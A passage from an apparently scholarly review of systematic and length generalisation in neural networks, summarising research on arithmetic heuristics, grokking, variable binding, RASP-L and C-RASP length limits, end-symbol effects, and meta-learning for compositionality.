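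Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to a property of one of the numbers in the problem, such as whether the first was even. Several such patterns together can pick out an exact answer that none could alone. Suppose one neuron raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three patterns, so it gets the highest total score.

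Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91 per cent of the important neurons to patterns they had defined. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points, and accuracy on other problems fell less. Accuracy fell much further when they instead switched off neurons for several patterns that a particular problem fitted. Switching off the same number of unrelated neurons reduced accuracy far less.

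The problems the model got wrong matched the patterns of slightly more neurons than the problems it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support. For instance, a neuron that responds to most even first numbers might fail to respond to "226 − 68 =". The model can then get one subtraction right and a very similar one wrong, for reasons unrelated to subtraction.

Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with both memorisation and a real algorithm. The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because enough of these patterns, if they never misfired, would solve every problem in the range. They still wouldn't be the method children learn, which works for numbers of any length. But that method needs separate digits, and Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single symbol. The researchers note that a model given numbers digit by digit might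 compute differently. They also identified the patterns by eye, so their findings may favour patterns that people easily recognise.

### Two facts in a row

To complete the two-step query "Barack's wife was born in", a model has to recall that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on invented facts of this kind. Their main experiments used 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. Every fact appeared in training by itself. The training data also included many two-step queries built from 38,000 of the facts, but none that used the other 2,000.

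After about 14,000 training steps, the network answered over 99 per cent of its training queries correctly but at most 9.2 per cent of new queries built from the 38,000 facts. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these new queries became almost perfect, a late improvement that researchers call grokking. On queries built from the other 2,000 facts, its accuracy was still zero after two million steps.

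Dziri and colleagues had found no late improvement when they trained GPT-3 on multiplication far beyond the usual stopping point. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' result, because Dziri and colleagues tested problems larger than any in training. Their test was closer to the one that Wang and colleagues' network never passed.

Wang and colleagues traced the calculation with a form of activation patching. They also used the logit lens, which converts a layer's activity into words as if that layer were the last. The table applies their findings to the example.

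| Layers | At the position of "wife" | At the position of "born in" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Combine "Barack" and "wife" to retrieve "Michelle" | Carry "born in" forward |
| 6 to 8 | Supply "Michelle" to the next position | Combine "Michelle" and "born in" to retrieve "1964" |

Each layer of an ordinary Transformer has its own weights, so a fact stored in the first five layers is available only there. The calculation has passed those layers by the time it retrieves "Michelle", and the network then needs a second copy of her birth year in layers 6 to 8. Training creates that copy only if the fact serves as the second step of some training query, because otherwise the copy would not reduce the error. When neither fact had appeared in a two-step query, the network still retrieved "Michelle" by layer 5, but the later layers did not store her birth year. As in the reversal curse, the network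 had learned the fact but could not use it where it was needed.

Wang and colleagues found support for this explanation in a different task, where they trained a network to compare two entities, for example by age. This also requires two facts, but the network can look them up at the same time, in the same layers, so one copy of each is enough. After long training, it succeeded even with facts it had never used in a comparison. They then returned to the two-step task and made the last four layers use the same weights as the first four. This network learned to combine facts it had seen only by themselves, though much more slowly than the other networks.

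They also explain why the network stops relying on memorised answers. With nine two-step queries in training for each of the 38,000 facts, memorising everything means storing 40,000 facts and 342,000 answers. A network that works in two steps needs to store at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 items. Weight decay favours the solution that needs less storage. Stronger weight decay and more two-step queries per fact each made the change come sooner, while a larger dataset with the same proportions made no difference.

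### Does sharing weights produce a general rule?

*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with networks that share weights between layers. The dataset was the same size, with 2,000 entities, 200 kinds of relation and 40,000 facts, of which 2,000 never appeared in two-step training queries. The network had learned its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, it began to retrieve the right intermediate person in queries about those 2,000 facts, but its answers took about a million steps to become reliable.

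When the researchers added training queries that used each of those facts in both steps, the network reached the same solution within 300,000 training steps. They therefore argue that the network forms a path for two-step queries early on, and that grokking is the gradual connection of more facts to that path over long training rather than the discovery of a new way to reason.

When the added queries used the facts only in the second step, accuracy again rose late, but the network was not retrieving the intermediate person. A late jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has started to follow the intended steps.

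He and colleagues then taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts, along with 8,000 old facts and the two-step queries that followed from them. When a query needed a new fact in the first step, the networks that worked in two steps could often answer it immediately. When the new fact was needed in the second step, they found the intermediate person but not the answer. Someone who had grasped the rule could use a new fact in either step without practice, so these networks had learned something narrower, even though shared weights had removed the obstacle that Wang and colleagues identified.

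### A hundred copies of BERT

Two networks with the same design and training data can also learn different things. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) describes fine-tuning 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

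On new examples from the same pool as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same answer 93.1 per cent of the time. McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies for a particular shortcut, the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. A model that takes this shortcut would wrongly conclude that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table gives the copies' accuracy on five kinds of test sentence for which the right answer is no.

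| First sentence | Does it imply this? | Lowest (per cent) | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist | The artist mentioned the senators | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors | The doctors saw the manager | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw | The banker called the tourists | 9 | 33 | 67 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists | The presidents saw the tourists | 12 | 45 | 72 |
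| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, so even the best copies had not mastered the difference between subject and object. They applied the shortcut less consistently than the others. Someone who tested only one copy might have concluded that BERT always confuses the doctor with the lawyer, or that it usually gets them right.

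McCoy and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights fit the training data equally well, so small accidents decide which set a copy ends up with. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes Juneja and colleagues' later analysis of the same 100 copies. The copies that did better on such sentences and those that relied on the shortcut were in separate regions of low training error, with higher error in between. The two kinds therefore seem to have settled on different solutions, and a little more training would probably not have turned one into the other.

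### When the training data fit two rules

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Tian Qin and colleagues trained Transformers to turn statements into questions, and varied how strongly the training data favoured one of two rules. The English rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary, which would produce "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Both rules gave the right answer for every question in training.

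The networks also learned to copy statements. The researchers varied the mixture of centre-embedded statements, which favour the English rule, and simpler ones, which favour moving the first auxiliary. They trained 50 networks on each mixture, using different random seeds. Every network was perfect on ordinary test questions.

When nearly all the statements were of one kind, most networks learned the rule that those statements favoured. With a more even mixture, the result depended on the random seed. On questions that distinguish the two rules, some networks ended with 100 per cent accuracy and others with zero. Many never settled, and their accuracy rose and fell throughout training. The average accuracy of such networks can be close to 50 per cent even though none of them settled near that value.

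The variety of sentence structures also mattered. When the copied statements all had clauses in the middle but fewer than five different structures, the networks applied the English rule to the structures they had seen and failed on others. With 5 to 20 structures, training was unstable. With at least 50, the networks reliably learned the general rule. These were small networks with a vocabulary of 72 words, so these thresholds may not apply to models trained on ordinary text.

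### Evidence for variables in Transformers

Following a rule such as "*x* twice" requires a network to keep the role *x* separate from whatever word fills it. *The relational processing limits of classic and contemporary neural network models* (Puebla, Martin and Doumas, 2019) reports that two designs that predate the Transformer had trouble with this. In one test, a character called Lois appeared in many training stories, but never in a restaurant. The networks then had to answer questions about a story in which Lois tipped the waiter. Each design scored below chance on at least one of three tests that changed which characters or objects usually filled a role.

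*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that a large Transformer can separate a pattern from the words that fill it. The researchers gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and asked it to complete a third. If the examples are "cat dog cat" and "sun pen sun", then "box tree" should continue with "box". If they are "cat dog dog" and "sun pen pen", it should continue with "tree". The words were chosen at random, so familiar word pairs could not help. The model was right 95 per cent of the time.

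Three groups of attention heads did most of the work, in this order:

- Heads in the early layers connect the last word of each example to the earlier word that matches it. They pass on where the match was but not which word it was, so "cat" and "sun" both receive the same label, A.
- Heads in the middle layers use the labels in the two examples to predict the label of the missing word.
- Heads in the later layers find the word with that label in the unfinished example, which here is "box".

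To test this account, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of prompts in which the same word had label A in one and label B in the other. Copying the activity of the early or middle heads from one prompt to the other shifted the model towards the answer that the other pattern required. The early heads also produced similar outputs for any two words with the same label, and different outputs for the same word when its label changed. The researchers conclude that the heads are necessary and sufficient for the task, based on these and other tests, including switching heads off.

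Llama3-70B had therefore learned from ordinary text to separate roles from fillers, a separation that Smolensky built into his networks by hand. But the task was very simple, and the result doesn't show that the model uses the same heads for agreement or possessives.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked when such mechanisms form. They trained Transformers the size of GPT-2 small on the same two patterns, with one example per problem. To test whether a network used a general label, they calculated the average difference in the network's activity between the two patterns at the end of the example. They then added this difference to its activity on new problems and counted how often its answer switched to the one the other pattern required.

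| What varied | Less varied data | Answers that switched (per cent) | More varied data | Answers that switched (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Size of the vocabulary | 100 | 5 | 500 or more | close to 100 |
| Number of patterns, with a vocabulary of 100 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Share of words that always had the same role | 100 per cent | near 0 | None | 98 |

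With 200 examples, the networks memorised the training data and failed on new problems. In the other comparisons they did well on ordinary new problems, even when almost no answers switched. Networks with and without a general label therefore looked alike on the ordinary test. Some of them differed on a harder test, in which the researchers reversed the words' roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words, each always in the same role, failed this test, but networks with much larger vocabularies passed.

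Variety in the training data mattered more than network design. A network made only of MLPs, with no attention, also switched its answer every time, although it took about twice as long to train as the Transformer. Li and Webb do not yet know how this network represents the labels. Their Transformers formed only the early heads that Yang and colleagues had found in Llama3-70B, and applied the pattern differently.

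A second task tested whether networks could bind names to descriptions. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the right answer is "tall". Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt had found that language models solve such problems by giving a name and its description a shared label, and Li and Webb's networks did the same. Changing the label changed the answer every time when any word could be a name or a description in training, but only 44 per cent of the time when each word always had the same role.

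### How a rule and a shortcut share a network

A network can contain both a rule and a shortcut. The components of a Transformer add their contributions together, so both can influence the same answer. Suppose a shortcut adds 3 to the score of the answer it supports, and a circuit that follows the rule adds 2. On most training examples they support the same answer, which scores 5. On a simple variant where they support different answers, the shortcut's answer scores 3 and the rule's scores 2, so the network answers incorrectly even though it contains the rule. Vegner and colleagues warn that behavioural tests can miss this kind of hidden ability.

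Training may do little to correct how much the network relies on each mechanism, because the error is already small when both give the right answer. Weight decay still favours whichever mechanism gives the same answers with smaller weights. In Wang and colleagues' networks, that was the two-step circuit, provided there were enough two-step queries for each fact. With few queries per fact, memorising the answers requires only slightly larger weights, and the network takes much longer to switch to the circuit.

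Li and Webb saw a similar change in networks with vocabularies of 50 or 100 words. These networks first solved new problems without a general label. After much more training, the share of answers that switched rose sharply. Accuracy had been high all along, so it did not reveal the change.

A general rule doesn't always replace narrow patterns during training. Nikankin and colleagues examined Pythia at regular points in its training, starting with the first at which it was good at arithmetic. Narrow patterns produced most of its correct answers at that point and still did at the end of training. The model kept adding neurons that responded to such patterns, and the researchers found no sign that a general method was replacing them.

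## Why does a rule learned on short sequences fail on longer ones?

Anyone who can copy a string of ten letters can, with patience, copy one of fifty. Transformers trained to copy short strings can only sometimes copy longer ones, depending largely on whether any symbol repeats.

### Copying by looking up the last symbol

Suppose a network has read the string "c a d b", followed by a marker that means "copy", and has written "c a" so far. To continue, it can find the last symbol it wrote, "a", in the original string and write the symbol after it, "d". Then it finds "d" and writes "b".

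Two attention heads are enough to copy a string of distinct symbols. A head in an early layer records at each position which symbol came before it, so if "d" follows "a" in the string, the "d" carries the label "after a". Once the network has written "a" in the copy, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds that label and copies the "d". Neither head depends on the length of the string, so the same weights work for any length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) trained Transformers on strings of up to 40 distinct symbols, and the networks then copied strings of 50 perfectly.

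Now suppose the string is "a b a a b" and the network has written "a b a". In the original, "a" comes before "b" twice and before "a" once. Looking up "a" therefore favours "b", but the correct symbol is "a". Looking up the last two symbols, "b a", would give the correct answer because that pair occurs only once. But two symbols can form only four different pairs and 32 different runs of five, so a long string will repeat many of them, often with different symbols after them. A network that relied on short runs could therefore copy most short strings and still fail on longer ones.

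The network could instead keep track of its place and fetch the fourth symbol after writing three. The symbol it needs is then always about one string length back. A network trained on strings of up to 40 symbols has never had to look back 50 positions to find the next symbol. When Zhou and colleagues used strings of only two different symbols, their networks failed on longer strings.

### The RASP-L conjecture

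Zhou and colleagues explain the difference with RASP-L, a restricted version of the programming language RASP. Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP to describe the computations a Transformer can perform. RASP has no loops, because a Transformer has a fixed number of layers. In RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or move one step along, but it cannot do arithmetic with positions, such as halving them.

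The RASP-L conjecture predicts that a Transformer that is nearly perfect at its training lengths will probably handle longer inputs if two conditions hold. The first is that a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. The second is that the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on those data. The table shows the networks' results.

| Task | Example | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
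|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 2, 5 → 2, 3, 4, 5 | Yes | Nearly perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | abbcbacb → b | Yes | Median of 50 per cent at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
| Copy distinct symbols | cadb → cadb | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Copy with two symbols | abaab → abaab | No | Failure |
| Tell whether the number of 1s is even | 1101 → no | No | Chance level at five or more symbols beyond training |
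| Add two numbers | 49 + 57 → 106 | No | Chance level at five or more symbols beyond training |

Variety mattered too. Networks trained to count with sequences of a single length did not generalise at all.

Zhou and colleagues claim only that these programs predict success, not that trained networks contain them. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) doubts that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large network with random starting weights is likely to mix many computations.

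### The formal version

RASP-L was not defined precisely enough to prove that a task has no RASP-L program. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore used a stricter language, called C-RASP, in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions that meet some condition, and add, subtract and compare such counts. An extended version can also look a fixed distance back and use repeating patterns of positions, such as odd and even. For example, a program can check whether a string contains "ab" by counting each "b" that directly follows an "a" and accepting the string if the count is at least 1.

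A C-RASP program can tell whether a string made up entirely of a's has an even length, because it only has to check whether the last position is even. No C-RASP program can tell whether a string of mixed symbols contains an even number of a's, although the two tasks look almost the same to a person.

Huang and colleagues' theorem describes an idealised learner. For each length *n*, the learner receives the correct outputs for all inputs of up to *n*/2 symbols and picks one of the simplest Transformers that reproduce them exactly. Simplicity is judged by the number of layers, the size and precision of the weights, and the amount of attention between distant positions. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then for every *n* above some threshold *N*₀, the chosen Transformer is correct on all inputs of up to *n* symbols. This is because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many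 procedures to consider. Each wrong one fails at some length, so once the training data cover all those lengths, only correct procedures remain.

They also proved that copying arbitrary strings and adding numbers of any size fall outside the theorem's guarantee. In a network of the kind the theorem requires, the second half of an input of 2*N* symbols can receive only *C* log *N* bits of information from the first half, where *C* is fixed. A random string of *N* a's and b's contains *N* bits. If *C* were 20 and the logarithm were base 2, the limit would be 133 bits for a string of 100 symbols, which is enough, but only 199 bits for a string of 1,000. A network could therefore copy every short string and still be unable to copy long ones.

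Huang and colleagues trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 sets of strings, each defined by a simple pattern. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the sets and proved that none exist for the other four. The Transformers generalised on the 13 sets with programs and failed on the other four, and the theory also predicted the results on the algorithmic problems. One task they failed was telling whether the last symbol other than "e" is "b", which requires remembering only one symbol. LSTMs did well on all 17 sets in earlier work, so the limit applies to Transformers but not to neural networks in general. Huang and colleagues chose their training settings by checking performance up to length 100, which gave the networks some help with longer inputs.

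### How long do the training sequences have to be?

The theorem does not give a value for *N*₀. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proved that no general method can calculate a sufficient training length from the size of a C-RASP program. For Transformers with fixed numerical precision, which include all real ones, a sufficient length exists but can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

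*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of result to explain an apparent counterexample. If no string contains more than 50 a's, a C-RASP program can check whether the number of a's is even by testing whether it is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50. The theory therefore predicts success, but Transformers fail on longer strings. Zetzsche and colleagues point out that the list makes the program long, so the number of training examples needed might grow exponentially with the limit. A program that checks for more than 50 a's only has to store the number 50, and Transformers learn such tasks well. The explanation fits the results, but the exponential growth is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove that checking for an even number needs that many examples.

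### Positions that never occurred in training

In many Transformers, the vector for a position that never occurred in training keeps its random initial value, like the vectors for unseen variable numbers in COGS. This alone could make a network fail on longer inputs. Both Zhou and colleagues and Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by placing short training examples at random points in a longer context, which trained all the position vectors. Their networks still could not copy longer strings with repeated symbols, so there must be another cause.

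In *Born a Transformer*, Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) used the same method to fine-tune a pretrained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights to copy a string, forwards or backwards, or to find the symbol next to a given one. After fine-tuning on inputs of up to 100 symbols, the model had perfect accuracy on inputs of 101 to 200 symbols for all six tasks that have a C-RASP program. Its accuracy dropped on the four tasks that have none, so pretraining had not removed the limit.

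Other ways of encoding position have not removed the problem either. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the same limits apply to RoPE and ALiBi, two widely used schemes based on the distance between words. Huang and colleagues found that Transformers without position codes could handle longer inputs when the C-RASP program for the task did not use positions.

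### Learning when to stop

A network normally ends its output by writing an end symbol. If all its training outputs are short, it may learn to stop after a certain number of symbols instead of when it has finished the task. To separate this problem from errors in content, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, trained some networks with the end symbol and others without it, then cut off the outputs at the right length. The table gives the networks' median accuracy over five runs on the SCAN length split.

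| Training and test | LSTM (per cent) | Transformer (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| With the end symbol, free to stop | 16 | 0 |
| With the end symbol, unable to stop early | 18 | 53 |
| Without the end symbol | 61 | 58 |

The Transformer failed mainly because it stopped too early. Preventing the LSTM from stopping hardly helped, because learning to predict the end symbol had also affected the rest of its output. Once the end symbol became its most likely prediction, the LSTM's internal state barely changed, and it repeated the last action or produced unrelated ones. On a bracket-matching task with sequences ten times as long as in training, LSTMs scored between 60 and 68 per cent with the end symbol and between 86 and 98 per cent without it. In German-to-English translation, leaving out the end symbol made no consistent difference.

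SCAN's length split is partly a test of new combinations, so stopping does not explain the whole failure. About 80 per cent of the test commands contain a phrase like "walk around left thrice", which needs too many actions to appear in training. When Newman and colleagues raised the training limit from 22 to 26 actions, which added examples of such phrases, the LSTM trained without the end symbol scored 83 per cent.

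Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, found that something besides the end symbol also makes networks stop early. They trained small Transformers to copy strings of 31 to 40 a's and b's. On longer strings, the networks stopped too soon, but what they had written was mostly correct. In another version, the researchers padded every output to exactly 70 symbols, so the end symbol always came in the same place. The networks still stopped copying too soon and started the padding. They had evidently learned how long the copied part usually was.

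### Writing out intermediate steps

A Transformer can get around its fixed number of layers by writing down intermediate results and reading them back. Zhou and colleagues labelled each symbol in the input and had their networks write whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All the networks trained on strings of up to 40 symbols then got strings of 50 right. But written steps lowered accuracy at finding the most frequent symbol, which the networks could already do without them. Zhou and colleagues chose steps that seem natural to people but need a longer RASP-L program than the task itself.

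Kraus and colleagues proved that written steps alone do not remove the limit. With a fixed vocabulary and standard position codes, the theory guarantees success on longer inputs only for problems that a circuit of fixed depth could solve. They also proved that a vocabulary that grows with the input removes this restriction if the steps are written in a suitable format. In this format, each position gets a unique label, or signpost, so the network can find it. Whenever a value changes, the network writes both the old and the new value. If a value started at 0, then changed from 0 to 1 three times and from 1 to 0 twice, it must now be 1. The network can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the most recent one.

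They tested these ideas on small Transformers trained on lengths of up to 30. To tell whether the number of 1s was even, the networks wrote "even" and "odd" alternately until they had written one more word than there were 1s. For 1101, this gives "even odd even odd", and the last word is the answer. The networks generalised well to length 60 with this format but failed with a more conventional one. On a task of tracking the order of five objects, networks using signposts succeeded at up to 1.7 times the training length, and recording changes as well improved generalisation further. These results come from the best three runs for each format, so a typical run may do worse.

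A model can also avoid long sequences by summarising its work at intervals and continuing from the summary. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that on Sudoku this let the total reasoning grow by orders of magnitude while each segment stayed close to training lengths. This is easier than handling a longer sequence, which remains hard to do reliably even with carefully tuned position codes.

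### Failures at familiar lengths

Real networks do not always behave like the idealised learner. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), Transformers became worse at long inputs if trained for too long. With weight decay, performance peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps. Without it, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55 per cent higher on a test of long inputs, but the score later fell to almost half. By contrast, weight decay and very long training had helped networks find a general solution in the experiments on two-step queries. The starting weights also matter. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), networks trained on identical data differed widely in how well they added numbers longer than those they had been trained to add.

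More seriously, both the conjecture and the theorem assume near-perfect or perfect performance at the training lengths, so they cannot explain why a network fails on "jump twice", which is shorter than most commands it trained on.

Some of these failures may still involve length, because a sequence of familiar length can contain a part of unfamiliar length. In Zavoral and colleagues' padded task, a string of 10 symbols needs 60 symbols of padding, but the training examples never had more than 39. The networks often wrote too little padding, even though the total length was 70 symbols, as in training. Zavoral and colleagues also describe earlier work in which translation models failed to copy long names inside sentences of ordinary length.

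Other failures have little to do with length. Veitsman and colleagues gave language models with 7 to 70 billion weights prompts containing strings of at most 50 symbols, far shorter than the texts such models train on. The models copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, though no C-RASP program can do this at every length. But they did badly at finding the symbol after the first occurrence of a repeated one, although a C-RASP program exists for this task. Veitsman and colleagues think that pretraining strengthens some abilities much more than others. The models did make mistakes when copying about 500 tokens of made-up Latin. Almost all of these began at tokens that had more than one possible successor in the text, where the last token alone was not enough to determine the next.

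## Can practice on many small languages make a network systematic?

More varied training data helped networks with "jump" and some new sentence structures, but each network still learned only one language. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, instead trained a network on 100,000 miniature languages so that it could practise working out a new language from a few examples. They call this method meta-learning for compositionality. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and here the network learns how to combine newly introduced words.

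### One training item

The table shows a simplified training item, based on an example by Goodale and Mascarenhas. The real answers are rows of coloured discs.

| Phrase | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | RED |
| fep | GREEN |
| kiki | BLUE |
| dax blicket | RED RED RED |
| fep blicket | GREEN GREEN GREEN |
| kiki blicket | ? |

The network receives all of this as a single input, with the query "kiki blicket" at the front, and has to produce BLUE BLUE BLUE. In the next item, "kiki" might mean RED, and "blicket" might swap the phrases on either side of it. Memorising what "kiki" means therefore doesn't help, and the network has to rely on the examples in each item.

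Each of Lake and Baroni's languages has four colour words and three function words, which repeat or rearrange the colours next to them. The network, a standard Transformer with about 1.4 million weights, received 14 study examples per language and answered ten new queries. It also practised reproducing the answers to the study examples. Its weights were trained in the usual way and then fixed for the test, so it could interpret a new language using only the examples in its input, much as a large language model uses examples in a prompt.

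Goodale and Mascarenhas consider this training closer to ordinary pretraining than to meta-learning. In a better-known form of meta-learning, the network keeps adjusting its weights when given a new task, and researchers can add new words at that point. Lake and Baroni's network cannot learn words outside its fixed vocabulary.

### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni tested people and the network on the same new language. Its words were nonsense, but in English its three function words would be "thrice", "surround" and "after":

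- "RED thrice" means RED RED RED.
- "GREEN surround RED" means GREEN RED GREEN.
- "RED after BLUE" means BLUE RED.

"GREEN surround RED after BLUE" therefore means BLUE GREEN RED GREEN. One colour word appeared only by itself in the study examples, like "jump" in SCAN, but some queries used it in longer phrases.

Twenty-five people learned the language from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen while they answered ten queries. They got 80.7 per cent of the queries right, and 72.5 per cent of those that needed a longer answer than any in the examples. These figures exclude five people who failed attention checks, and answers from stages where a participant could not reproduce the study examples within three attempts.

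The best of ten training runs produced a network that got every query right when it gave its most probable answer. When it chose answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, it scored 82.4 per cent overall and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers. Some of its mistakes resembled people's, such as translating every word into exactly one colour, as if the language had no function words.

But Lake and Baroni had trained the network to make such mistakes. They replaced the correct answer with a typical human error in a fifth of the training queries, a share they chose to match people's accuracy. The similarity between 82.4 and 80.7 per cent is therefore weak evidence that the network works as people do. A comparison with ordinary training is more informative. When they trained the same kind of Transformer on just the 14 study examples, it got none of the queries right in any of ten runs,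 so practice on other languages clearly taught the network something it could use in a new one.

### Results on SCAN and COGS

For SCAN, Lake and Baroni made practice items by shuffling the words and actions in the training set. "Walk twice" might become "jump twice", with the answer LOOK LOOK. Each item included ten study examples from which the network could work out that item's meanings. In the test, all words had their normal meanings, and one study example showed that "jump" means JUMP. The table gives average percentage accuracy over five runs.

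| Test | Ordinary training | Practice with shuffled meanings |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, "around right" | 48.87 | 99.96 |
| SCAN, "opposite right" | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, 18 lexical cases | 93.92 | 99.13 |

On the SCAN length split and the three structural cases in COGS, the network scored zero even with this practice.

Shuffling removes the imbalance that made "jump" so hard, because "jump" and JUMP both appear in many practice items with longer commands, although usually not together. But shuffling also builds in the assumption that "jump", "walk" and the other shuffled words are interchangeable, which is much of what the test is meant to measure.

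Lake and Baroni made stronger assumptions for COGS. They sorted words into classes, such as 406 common nouns and 103 names, and shuffled meanings within each class. They also occasionally replaced a common noun with a name, which helps with cases like "Charlie". They argue that a learner could discover these classes from words' contexts, but their network did not have to. The improvement on COGS was modest because longer ordinary training had already solved most of the lexical cases.

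Shuffling words doesn't create longer commands or new sentence structures, which probably explains the scores of zero. Lake and Baroni classify these cases as tests of productivity, the ability to handle ever longer and more complex expressions. They consider productivity largely distinct from systematicity. That description fits deeper nesting better than it fits "The cake on the table burned", which is shorter than many training sentences and only puts a familiar kind of phrase in a new position.

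### What Lake and Baroni claimed

Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because a standard network without added symbolic machinery had matched or exceeded human systematicity. They added that the method works when a new language resembles the practice languages closely enough to be in-distribution, even if the queries differ from the study examples, but that it does not give the network forms of generalisation it has never practised. They had not tested the method on the full complexity of natural language.

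Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, generalise the idea, arguing that networks can overcome several long-standing weaknesses if training rewards a skill and provides opportunities to practise it. They attribute some of large language models' success to this, because predicting varied text gives the models practice at many tasks. Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that, despite this practice, GPT-4 scored only 58 per cent on Lake and Baroni's task.

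### New queries in the same language

Goodale and Mascarenhas kept Lake and Baroni's test language and study examples but generated 100 new queries. They used a network trained only on correct answers, which had generalised best. For each query, they tried every assignment of nonsense words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none.

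They compared the network's answers to two very similar queries. Suppose RED is the colour whose word appears only by itself in the study examples. The network correctly answered "RED surround RED after RED thrice", one of Lake and Baroni's own queries. It often failed on "BLUE surround RED after RED thrice", for which the right answer is RED RED RED BLUE RED BLUE. This second query and its answer each have only six symbols, well within the lengths the network had practised.

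How often the network failed depended on which colour's word appeared only by itself. The table gives its accuracy on this query, in per cent. Brenden Lake had suggested shuffling the study examples, in case one particular order was causing the failures.

| Colour shown only by itself | Original order | Shuffled order |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62 | 73 |
| Blue | 56 | 60 |
| Red | 54 | 76 |
| Purple | 50 | 69 |
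| Pink | 38 | 67 |
| Yellow | 16 | 41 |
| Average | 46 | 64 |

Some of the wrong answers would be right if "BLUE surround" applied to everything after it. The study examples do not support this reading, but accepting it raises the averages to 70 and 86 per cent. Shuffling therefore helped considerably, and the original order had made the network look worse than it was. But neither the order of the examples nor the choice of colour affects what the words mean, so a learner that followed the rules would not be sensitive to either.

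### Rules outside the practised range

All the function words in training produced between two and eight colours when applied to single colour words. Goodale and Mascarenhas replaced "thrice" with rules that output a colour a different number of times. Within the training range, accuracy fell as that number rose. The network could not learn to output a colour nine times, or even once, which means leaving it unchanged. With these rules it also failed to copy answers already in its input.

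Lake and Baroni's stated limit covers these failures, because the rules lie outside the practised range. But a network can also fail within that range. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without rules that produce four colours, it could not reliably learn "four times", although it had practised with smaller and larger numbers. Giving every length from two to eight equal weight in training did not help either, and the resulting network struggled to generalise at all.

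Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, found a similar limit with colour words, each of which had meant exactly one colour in training. They gave the network study examples from which it could work out that "dax" meant BLUE YELLOW. The network reproduced all the examples correctly, but when the query was just "dax", it answered with a single colour.

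The experiments also show that the network did more than recall complete rules. Willkomm and colleagues built new rules from an arrangement of inputs and a pattern of seven outputs that were each familiar but had never occurred together. The network scored 95 per cent on these rules and 96 per cent on similar ones from its training data.

### How new were the test languages?

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, examined the 200 languages that Lake and Baroni had kept out of training to check the network's progress. If we ignore which nonsense word stands for which colour or rule, 179 of them used three function rules that had already occurred together in training. A good score on these languages mostly shows that the network can attach new words to familiar rules.

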